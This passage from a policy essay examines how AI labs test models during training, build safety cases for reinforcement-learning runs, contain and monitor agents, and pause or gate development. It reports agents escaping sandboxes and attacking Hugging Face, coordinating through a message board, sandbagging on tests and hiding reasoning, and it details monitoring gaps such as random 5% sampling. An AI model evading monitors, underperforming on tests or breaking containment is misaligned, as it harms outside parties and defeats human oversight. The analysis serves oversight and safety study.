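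A company can also compare a checkpoint with an older model whose abilities it already knows. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for this during pre-training in some cases. If testers use a checkpoint of the older model from the same stage of training, poor elicitation should lower both scores by a similar amount.

OpenAI treats the result of even a carefully prepared test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. A low score from a half-trained model is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe, though a high score is strong evidence of danger.

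### Intervals measured in effective compute

The early policies spaced tests mainly by effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 rule was to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, Anthropic described testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Its interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

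If a new model uses twice as much computation as the last one and its training methods are 1.5 times as efficient, its effective compute is three times as high. OpenAI's old rule would have required a test by that point, but a fourfold rule would not.

These rules use multiples because models have tended to improve by roughly similar amounts each time their training compute doubles. A model may gain about as much between 1 and 2 units of compute as between 50 and 100. Testing after every unit would then produce many nearly identical results late in the run.

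Such a rule also adapts when progress speeds up. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a company's best model would take about seven and a half months to advance fourfold. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and a fourfold advance would take less than four months. By contrast, a rule requiring a test every six months would allow a threefold advance between tests at the slower rate and a ninefold advance at the faster one.

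### A 100-day training run

The drawback of spacing tests by multiples of computation is that the longest gap comes at the end of the run, when the model is most capable. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and uses the same amount of computation each day. If the company tests at every fourfold increase and the last test falls on day 100, the three before it fall on about days 25, 6 and 1.6. The company does three-quarters of the training between the last two tests.

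A dangerous ability could appear just after a test. The company would then have to wait for the next test, run it and respond to the result:

longest time unaddressed = interval + test time + response time

The table assumes that a test takes 7 days and a response takes 10.

| Rule | Days on which tests fall | Longest interval | Longest time unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sixfold increase | 0.5, 3, 17, 100 | 83 days | 100 days |
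| Every fourfold increase | 1.6, 6, 25, 100 | 75 days | 92 days |
| Every doubling | 1.6, 3, 6, 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 50 days | 67 days |
| Every two weeks | 14, 28, 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 days | 31 days |

In this example, testing every two weeks requires no more tests than the doubling rule but cuts the longest period without a test by more than half. The doubling rule puts five of its seven tests in the first quarter of the run, when the model is least likely to be dangerous. A developer could reasonably start with compute-based tests and switch to testing at fixed time intervals once the model is nearly as capable as the last model the developer fully tested.

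A rule may also produce fewer tests than the table suggests. METR quotes Anthropic's 2025 version, which measured the fourfold increase in effective compute from the last comprehensively assessed model, not from the start of the run. If a new model finished training with three times the effective compute of that older model, the compute rule would never have required a comprehensive test. Anthropic's second trigger was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, but a 100-day run could easily end before that.

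Once tests are frequent, test time and response time account for more than half of the total. The response can take longer than ten days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra's workloads were still paused because OpenAI hadn't finished moving them to more secure systems. The pause reduced the risk from the model's own actions but did less to reduce the risk of theft.

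The formula also holds only if the test works. If a test misses the ability, the company has to wait another interval, and in the fourfold example there is no later test within the run. Testing more often gives the company more chances to notice the ability, but a test that missed it because of poor elicitation would probably miss it again if repeated unchanged.

Monitoring is much faster. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system picking up worrying activity during training. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. But monitoring detects only what a model does, and a model may be able to write a dangerous cyberattack weeks before anyone asks it to. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as running the models being monitored. If a company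 can spare that much for monitoring, it is hard to argue that automated tests every two weeks would take too much.

### Why reinforcement learning breaks the compute rules

Suppose the last 20 days of the 100-day run are reinforcement learning. That stage adds only 25% to the computation used in the first 80 days, so neither rule requires a test until the stage ends on day 100. The previous test would be on day 50 under the doubling rule and on day 25 under the fourfold rule. Yet the model may learn during this stage to use tools, check its own work and keep going for hours.

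RL can have a large effect because the model has already learned a great deal about subjects such as programming and chemistry in pre-training. Rewarding success makes the model more likely to use that knowledge well, which can take much less computation than learning it. One reason OpenAI gave for relying more on automated tests in 2025 was that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. In announcing the change, it added that it could sometimes improve models without a major new training run.

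In principle, effective compute can include such gains. A company would measure how much better the model had become at relevant tasks, then estimate how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement. Anthropic's 2025 rule worked roughly like this, using automated tests to define a fourfold increase. But this means the company has to run one test to find out whether another is due. That is practical if the first test is a quick screening, but it only works if someone runs the screening during RL.

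RL can also change a model's behaviour during a training run, as it did in the training behind the Hugging Face attack. A checkpoint test that only counted the agents' unauthorised messages would have missed the rise in serious ones, so testers need to record both how often unauthorised actions happen and how serious they are.

### How large a safety margin?

A company needs time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous, so its tests should trigger a warning at a lower level of ability. Anthropic's first policy called for testing during training for "warning signs" of the next danger level, and its early plan was to set the warning level at no more than one-sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level.

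The 100-day example shows whether that is enough. Suppose the model scores just below the warning level on day 25. The next test under the fourfold rule is on day 100, and the company finishes testing and responding on day 117. If training continues at the same speed, the model will by then have used 117 / 25, or about 4.7 times, the compute it had used by day 25. A sixfold margin covers this increase, but a fourfold margin doesn't, even though it matches the interval between tests.

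With tests every two weeks, a model that scores just below the warning level on day 56 is tested again on day 70, and the company has responded by day 87. The margin then only has to cover a factor of 87 / 56, or about 1.6. Frequent testing therefore lets a company set the alarm closer to the dangerous level and have fewer false alarms. A company that gets an alarm long before any real danger may start to ignore alarms or find reasons to dismiss them.

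These margins depend on a steady relationship between compute and ability, which RL can break. During RL, a margin defined by tasks is safer. For example, the company could set the warning level at the point where a model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack with human help, well before it can carry out the whole attack alone. Someone still has to judge whether the model has reached that level, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research shows that this can be difficult even for people with the same confidential data. Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards at each.

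### What current policies require

Companies have since largely moved away from fixed compute intervals. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no doubling rule. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. The other rules in the table come from METR's December 2025 comparison of policies.

| Company | When it tests |
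|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before release, before some internal uses, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Google DeepMind | At various points in development, for example after a pre-training or later training run |
| Microsoft | During pre-training, after it and before release, and at least every six months |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint, with more tests if the model does well enough |
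| Amazon | On an ongoing basis, including during training |
| Naver | Every three months for loss-of-control risks, or sooner after a sixfold increase in performance |

Microsoft and Amazon promise tests during training, but they don't limit how long a run can go between tests. In Google DeepMind's example, the first test could come after pre-training has ended. Naver, a South Korean company, has the clearest rule, which is to test quarterly, but a 100-day run could still include only one test.

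OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is vaguer still, saying that risk assessment "may take place" during development. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on detailed risk reports and arguments for safety instead of the company's earlier fixed safety levels. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

There is a good case for this flexibility. Testing at each doubling of compute was fairly sensible when most improvement came from pre-training, but a company that followed the rule exactly could have tested too often early on and missed a large gain from RL. However, outsiders can hardly check whether a company chose an "appropriate" checkpoint, while they could check a fixed interval if they had the dates and the compute figures. A better replacement for the doubling rule would be a maximum number of days between tests, with extra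 tests after a change of training stage, a new set of tools or an unexpected jump in scores.

Frequent testing will matter more if AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes making an advance in about four weeks as large as the one between its o1 and o3 models. At that pace, a company that tested every six months would make more than six such advances between tests.

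### Forecasting a model's abilities

A good forecast gives a company time to prepare before any checkpoint is dangerous. In 2023 OpenAI promised that if it forecast a "high" risk level, it would have stronger security ready by the time a model reached that level.

Companies usually train smaller models in the same way and extend the trend to the full model. Suppose that models with 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 of the planned compute solve 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of hacking tasks. Each fourfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points, so the simplest forecast for the full model is 40%. The company can update this forecast as it tests checkpoints from the real run, and a checkpoint that scores far above the trend is a reason to bring forward the next full test.

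Success on long tasks is harder to forecast because it can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. At 90% per step the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. A company that measured only completed attacks would see an abrupt gain, but it would have more warning if it also measured single steps.

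Recent experience suggests that trends across earlier models can predict the next model's abilities poorly. Anthropic's earlier trend implied a gain of 2.6 points on its own scale over the 61 days between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview, but the actual gain was about 8. Anthropic presumably knew how much computation had gone into Mythos Preview and could have made a better forecast. The comparison is between two finished models, so it doesn't show that any ability appeared abruptly during a training run.

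OpenAI's experience with Astra is better evidence that companies can run out of time. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August 2026, after finding signs that Astra might be at that level in cybersecurity, it was announcing further changes to the framework and still rebuilding its research systems. It did at least find the signs before release, and it delayed its largest planned RL run so that it could first do smaller runs and study the resulting models. Starting with smaller runs is right, although they may not reveal behaviour that only appears when training is longer or involves more agents.

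### Models that recognise tests

A capable model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a model sandbagged throughout training, testing it more often would produce a greater number of misleading results.

For tests of ability, OpenAI proposes either elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have achieved. Fine-tuning on similar tasks can help overcome sandbagging because it rewards the model for doing its best. Testing a series of checkpoints also provides evidence that a single test at release can't. If scores on ordinary programming keep rising while scores on hacking suddenly fall, testers have good reason to suspect that the model is sandbagging, or at least that it has started refusing.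 Earlier checkpoints may be too weak to recognise a test, which makes them a useful baseline.

Tests of behaviour are harder to repair than tests of ability. Testers can train a model to show how well it can hack, but training it to show whether it would attack another company when it thinks nobody is watching would change the behaviour they want to measure. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for RL recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tracking this is useful, but a low rate may only mean that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicions.

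More realistic tests would also help, especially long tasks, since OpenAI's earlier evaluations missed the faults that appeared when staff used its long-running model for real work. Testing a model that works for days may itself take days, which adds to the test time in the formula. Outside researchers may find weaknesses that the company's staff have overlooked. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run, and that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will analyse models during training. If researchers can interpret a model's internal activity, they could detect that it has recognised a test even when its answers don't show it.

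## What should a developer have to show before training starts or continues?

Before a company continues a training run, someone has to judge whether the sandbox will hold and whether monitoring will catch anything that gets through, even if test results are good. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers put this kind of evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning.

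### The parts of a safety case

Anthropic wants safety cases to be clear and checkable, and has published sketches of some. Ideally, a safety case would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model. A full one could be hundreds of pages long. The table gives a bare outline of one for a hypothetical 30-day RL run.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The run has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm outside the company |
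| Setting | One named starting checkpoint, a fixed set of programming tasks, and sandboxes with no internet connection |
| Evidence | Tests of the checkpoint, attempts by strong models to break out of the same sandboxes, and records from earlier runs |
| What voids it | A new tool or type of task, more ability than the company assumed, an escape, or a failure of the monitoring |

A developer might reach a figure like 1 in 10,000 by multiplying three probabilities, invented here for illustration: a 20% chance that the model seriously tries to escape, a 1% chance that the attempt succeeds and a 5% chance that monitoring then misses it. But a model capable of escaping may also be able to mislead the monitor. If monitoring would miss half of all successful escapes, the risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit. A reviewer should therefore look hardest at whether the safeguards could fail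 together.

A safety case for RL also goes out of date quickly, because RL is meant to change the model. Tests of the checkpoint from day 1 may be poor evidence about the model on day 30. It makes sense to decide before the run what would void the case, while nobody has a reason to explain away an awkward result. For example, the escape of 20 September 2026 would have voided any case that relied on the model having no route to the live internet.

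### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI published guidelines for such cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The Indian Express groups the technical advice into alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The advice on alignment training is mainly to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Developers should have both agents and people check the training tasks, and adjust the scorers to penalise models that exploit their environment. Automated scorers shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is doing.

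To test containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and research systems, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs as the attackers, after a safety analysis of the exercise itself. It also wants developers to attack every service that a model could touch during training, and to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

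Monitoring should be live and miss very little, even if that means more false alarms. A serious alert should reach a person on call, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. The automatic pause would help when staff are asleep or busy, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff looked into an alert about agents passing messages and advised against stopping the run.

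According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also call for several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case. Any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to create training data or score other models, so that they can undo the effects.

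thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff too. That seems sensible, because senior managers share much the same pressure to keep a run going.

OpenAI attached two large caveats. The guidelines cover only RL, not pre-training or internal and external use. OpenAI also calls a true safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match, because models become complex in new ways as they become more capable. By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Those safety cases could still fall well short of the ideal.

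### Training without live internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. It reasons that it can't yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it has to restrict what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Each model works in a sandbox with few privileges, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that separates the model from the real one). Further barriers cut the whole group of machines off from the internet.

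OpenAI tested these barriers by having teams of its own agents try to break through them. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let the agents leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI made repairs and reported only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Finding so many flaws is good evidence that the red-teaming was serious, but weaker evidence that few flaws remain.

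This account comes from OpenAI, and outside checking has been limited. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

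Working offline also has a drawback, because a model learning to do research must then practise on stored copies of web pages, and a poor copy can make its task impossible. The September escape began when an offline search tool returned unrelated results, so the quality of the offline substitute affects safety as well as training.

### How quickly monitoring works

OpenAI describes its monitoring as a series of checks, each using more resources than the last. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to another model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can then go through the full record. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares that record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

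OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the second check, because the classifiers may not recognise new kinds of misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaved 100 separate times without being flagged, the chance that the sample would include at least one instance is 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). If it misbehaved only once, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore a good way to find repeated misbehaviour, but a poor way to stop a single harmful act.

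OpenAI puts the extra computation for monitoring at about 20%, though it varies between tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If that overhead applied to an entire 100-day run on fixed hardware, the run would take 120 days. The real delay should be shorter, because reinforcement learning also uses computation to adjust the weights, and that step needs no such monitoring.

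The detection times are OpenAI's own figures as well. In September its system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

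OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the original test, so turning them on is an improvement. But the replay is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already studied the attack when it expanded the system. OpenAI has published no independent validation of the result.

Detection is also no longer the slowest step. Once someone decides to stop a task, OpenAI's Control Room can do so within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop running until it recovers. Yet in September about two and a half hours passed between the alert and the end of the run. OpenAI had already announced a 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert or pausing the activity, so either staff gave the alert a lower priority or they missed the limit by about two hours.

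### Can a safety case cover a system nobody understands?

thezvi thinks that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement on current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is about enumeration, where a developer lists the ways a run could go wrong and answers them one by one. The argument then covers only what somebody thought of. Before May 2026, few people would have listed the possibility that agents meant to work alone would set up a message board and organise an attack.

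Aviation is a poor model here for a related reason. An engineer can test a part until it breaks and expect the next identical part to behave in much the same way, but a training run is supposed to produce a model that behaves differently from the one the company tested.

A safety case can rest on containing the model instead of understanding it. If a machine has no connection to the outside world, a program running on it can't attack another company over the internet, whatever its goals. This is a good reason to begin with containment, which is roughly what OpenAI has done. But nobody can run a large training system without software, staff and some connections, and the evidence that these are secure comes from attacks no more skilled than today's best model could carry out. If the run produces a model much better at hacking, that evidence may no longer apply.

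thezvi also wants a company to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. That would be a valuable addition. A company with a good sandbox could otherwise go for months without recording an incident while its models tried harder and harder to get out.

Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that before doing any RL, OpenAI should have to guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses. He thinks OpenAI instead assumes that RL must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. thezvi would accept some risk if the possible damage were limited and the company could pay for it. An absolute guarantee is probably impossible, but Heelan is right to put the burden of proof on the developer, because Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test and had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

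### What company policies require during development

OpenAI's main safety policy, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

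This is the right principle, but the threshold is very high. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that. A model can cause considerable trouble for outsiders well before it reaches the Critical level. The September guidelines are more useful for such cases because they apply to every frontier RL run.

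In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It announced changes in August, and in late September it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It appears not to have published a replacement by early December. Its separate document for regulators is narrower, covering models in external use and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

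METR compared early company policies and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in that situation. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

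The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world may be no safer. But the new condition means that Anthropic would pause only when it would lose relatively little by pausing. If two equally advanced companies both followed this rule, neither would have to stop, however dangerous their models were. Each would also be most tempted to neglect safety when they were this close.

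### What stopping has cost

Both companies nevertheless stopped or delayed training in 2026. OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Sam Altman said model abilities had begun to advance faster than the company could ensure safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

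Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company wanted more time to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the decision.

| What stopped (2026) | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on models intended for release, August | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
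| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | To study smaller runs and gather evidence of alignment first |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | To strengthen containment after an escape |
| Anthropic's pre-training of its next model, from November to January | At least six weeks | To improve weight security and alignment |

Neither company has said how much these delays cost. OpenAI said that its new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research. In a briefing covered by Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was committed to higher standards even when they slowed development. Still, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so pauses of two weeks or less were evidently compatible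 with a fast release schedule.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He put the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that.

Investors didn't seem alarmed by the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the shares were also joining a major set of stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

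TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the stronger criticism that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. TechTrenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

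Anthropic's delay also comes before pre-training, which gives the company time to improve its security before the new weights exist. OpenAI's pauses lacked this advantage because they came after it had models that someone could steal and that had already caused trouble. Six weeks may not be enough, since some defences against the most capable states may take years to build. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

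### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed rules for the whole industry on the day Anthropic announced its delay. OpenAI's proposal builds on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested limits that developers would agree not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. He gave no initial limit or starting date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

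Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the first limit would depend mainly on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

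Amodei asked for legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the authorities block releases that posed unacceptable risks. He would also block training beyond certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. His most specific proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has started a voluntary wait of 14 days.

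Such a wait would slow development most when AI is speeding it up most. The table shows how fast new models would arrive, compared with no wait, if developers built each model with its predecessor's help and couldn't start work on the next one until the wait was over.

| Time to build each model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% of the original pace | 57% |
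| 10 days | 42% of the original pace | 10% |

In practice the effect would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models. Anthropic also exempts safety research from its 14-day wait. TechTrenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. The line between safety research and other work is blurry, since better monitoring tools, for example, may also help a company train stronger models.

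### Measuring how capable a model is

OpenAI wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Suppose a model gives the correct next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The cube root of their product, 1/64, is 1/4, and perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

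The measure changes smoothly as pre-training improves a model, so companies can forecast it. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. Another may split the word into two tokens and give each a probability of 1/4. The two predictions are equally good, but the second model's perplexity is 4. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character on an agreed text.

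Correcting for RL is harder. Perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki also acknowledges, so a company could stay under the limit in pre-training and then use RL to make the model far more capable. The incidents of 2026 involved models that had learned through RL to use tools and persist at hard tasks. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss much of what made them dangerous, and the "other evaluations" that OpenAI wants alongside it would have to detect most of the danger.

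### Competition and enforcement

OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is a fair argument, because a company gives up less by stopping if its rivals have to stop at the same point, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have argued for continued rapid development.

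Even companies that want to coordinate may not be legally free to do so. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay products can look like a cartel. A legal requirement would largely avoid this problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, but a voluntary body can't bind a company that doesn't join.

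OpenAI leaves open who would enforce its limits and what role governments would have. Amodei is clearer that the rules should be mandatory, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with him on liability but doubts that mandatory risk reports would be very effective, because a company could meet the written requirements without taking the reports seriously.

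The same difficulty applies to a limit on a model's ability. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, but the figures come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. An inspector could run the company's checkpoints on text the company had never seen. The inspector would need access to every checkpoint that might be over the limit, including those the company did not plan to release.

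## Should a model have to pass a test before staff may use it?

After training a useful model, a company has to decide when its staff may start giving it real work. A gate on internal use is a condition the model must meet before it gets access to the company's code and research. The condition can be a good enough test result, a minimum waiting time or both.

The purpose of requiring a test before staff may use a model is to keep a poorly understood model from acting on the company's systems or influencing later models. The requirement doesn't prevent theft. It also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since a company has to run safety tests before it can approve a model for staff use.

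### Which uses count

Anthropic's voluntary rule is narrow. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company promises not to apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Under this wording, staff could use the model on the first day to draft a contract, repair the billing system or do safety research, which Anthropic exempts. The rule may keep a new model from speeding up work on its successor, but an agent repairing the billing system can still damage it.

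*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sets out a much broader rule, which would block every internal use except safety testing until the waiting period ended. Staff could test whether the model deceives people, for example, but couldn't have it write code for an unrelated safety experiment.

Training the same model further wouldn't count as use, so a run could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought this would give companies a reason to test fewer checkpoints. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay, and a company could then apply them all at once.

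Some work is harder to classify because no employee asks for it, such as when one model writes training data for another or scores its answers. If this work doesn't count as use, a model that nobody has cleared could shape its successor. annawang's wording seems to cover such work, but Anthropic's is less clear, because producing training data isn't obviously "research". A safer rule would count any output that goes into a different model as use.

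### Does every new checkpoint need a new review?

Under annawang's rule, the wait starts when the company files a hash of the checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short code that software calculates from the weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The auditor can therefore check later that staff are using the same checkpoint, without holding a copy of the model.

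Each checkpoint would need its own hash and its own wait. If a company filed a checkpoint's hash on 1 March under a 10-day rule, staff could use that checkpoint from 11 March. If testers found a fault on 8 March and engineers corrected it the same day with a little more training, the corrected version would be a new checkpoint, and staff couldn't use it until 18 March. This delay is awkward because the corrected version is probably safer, although a correction can also introduce a new fault.

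The waits can overlap, so frequent updates wouldn't delay use indefinitely. If a company filed a new checkpoint every week, then after the first 10 days its newest cleared checkpoint would always be between 10 and 17 days old.

annawang also mentions a looser version, in which the wait for one checkpoint would cover others that are sufficiently similar. That would make small corrections easier, but somebody would have to decide what "similar" means. A reasonable compromise would be a short repeat of the tests after a small correction, and a full review after a new stage of reinforcement learning or when staff want to give the model new tools.

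The rule would cover a family of checkpoints only once any of them was both above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Measuring from the last model that waited makes it harder to avoid the rule by moving in small steps. If "substantially" meant 5 points on a capability index (an invented figure) and each new model gained 2, the first two models could skip the wait, but the third would have to wait because it would be 6 points above the last model that did.

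There would also be an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could clear the new model early, but only for use in that incident. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

### What companies do now

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, the sandbox provides much of the protection. During internal deployment, staff may connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, safeguards in the surrounding system and live monitoring. It watches especially for models that get around security limits or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go.

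The review matters because a safety case for training can rest on the claim that the model cannot reach the live internet, which stops being true once an employee connects it. The company then needs new evidence that the model behaves well with more access and that the monitors will detect it if it doesn't. OpenAI conducts the review itself, so the protection depends on how willing its managers are to refuse approval.

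Anthropic has been more cautious in at least one case since it gave staff Mythos Preview. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The 14-day rule is an experiment, and Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait.

Google DeepMind's tests during development would work as a gate only if staff had to wait for the results.

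### Proposals from mild to strict

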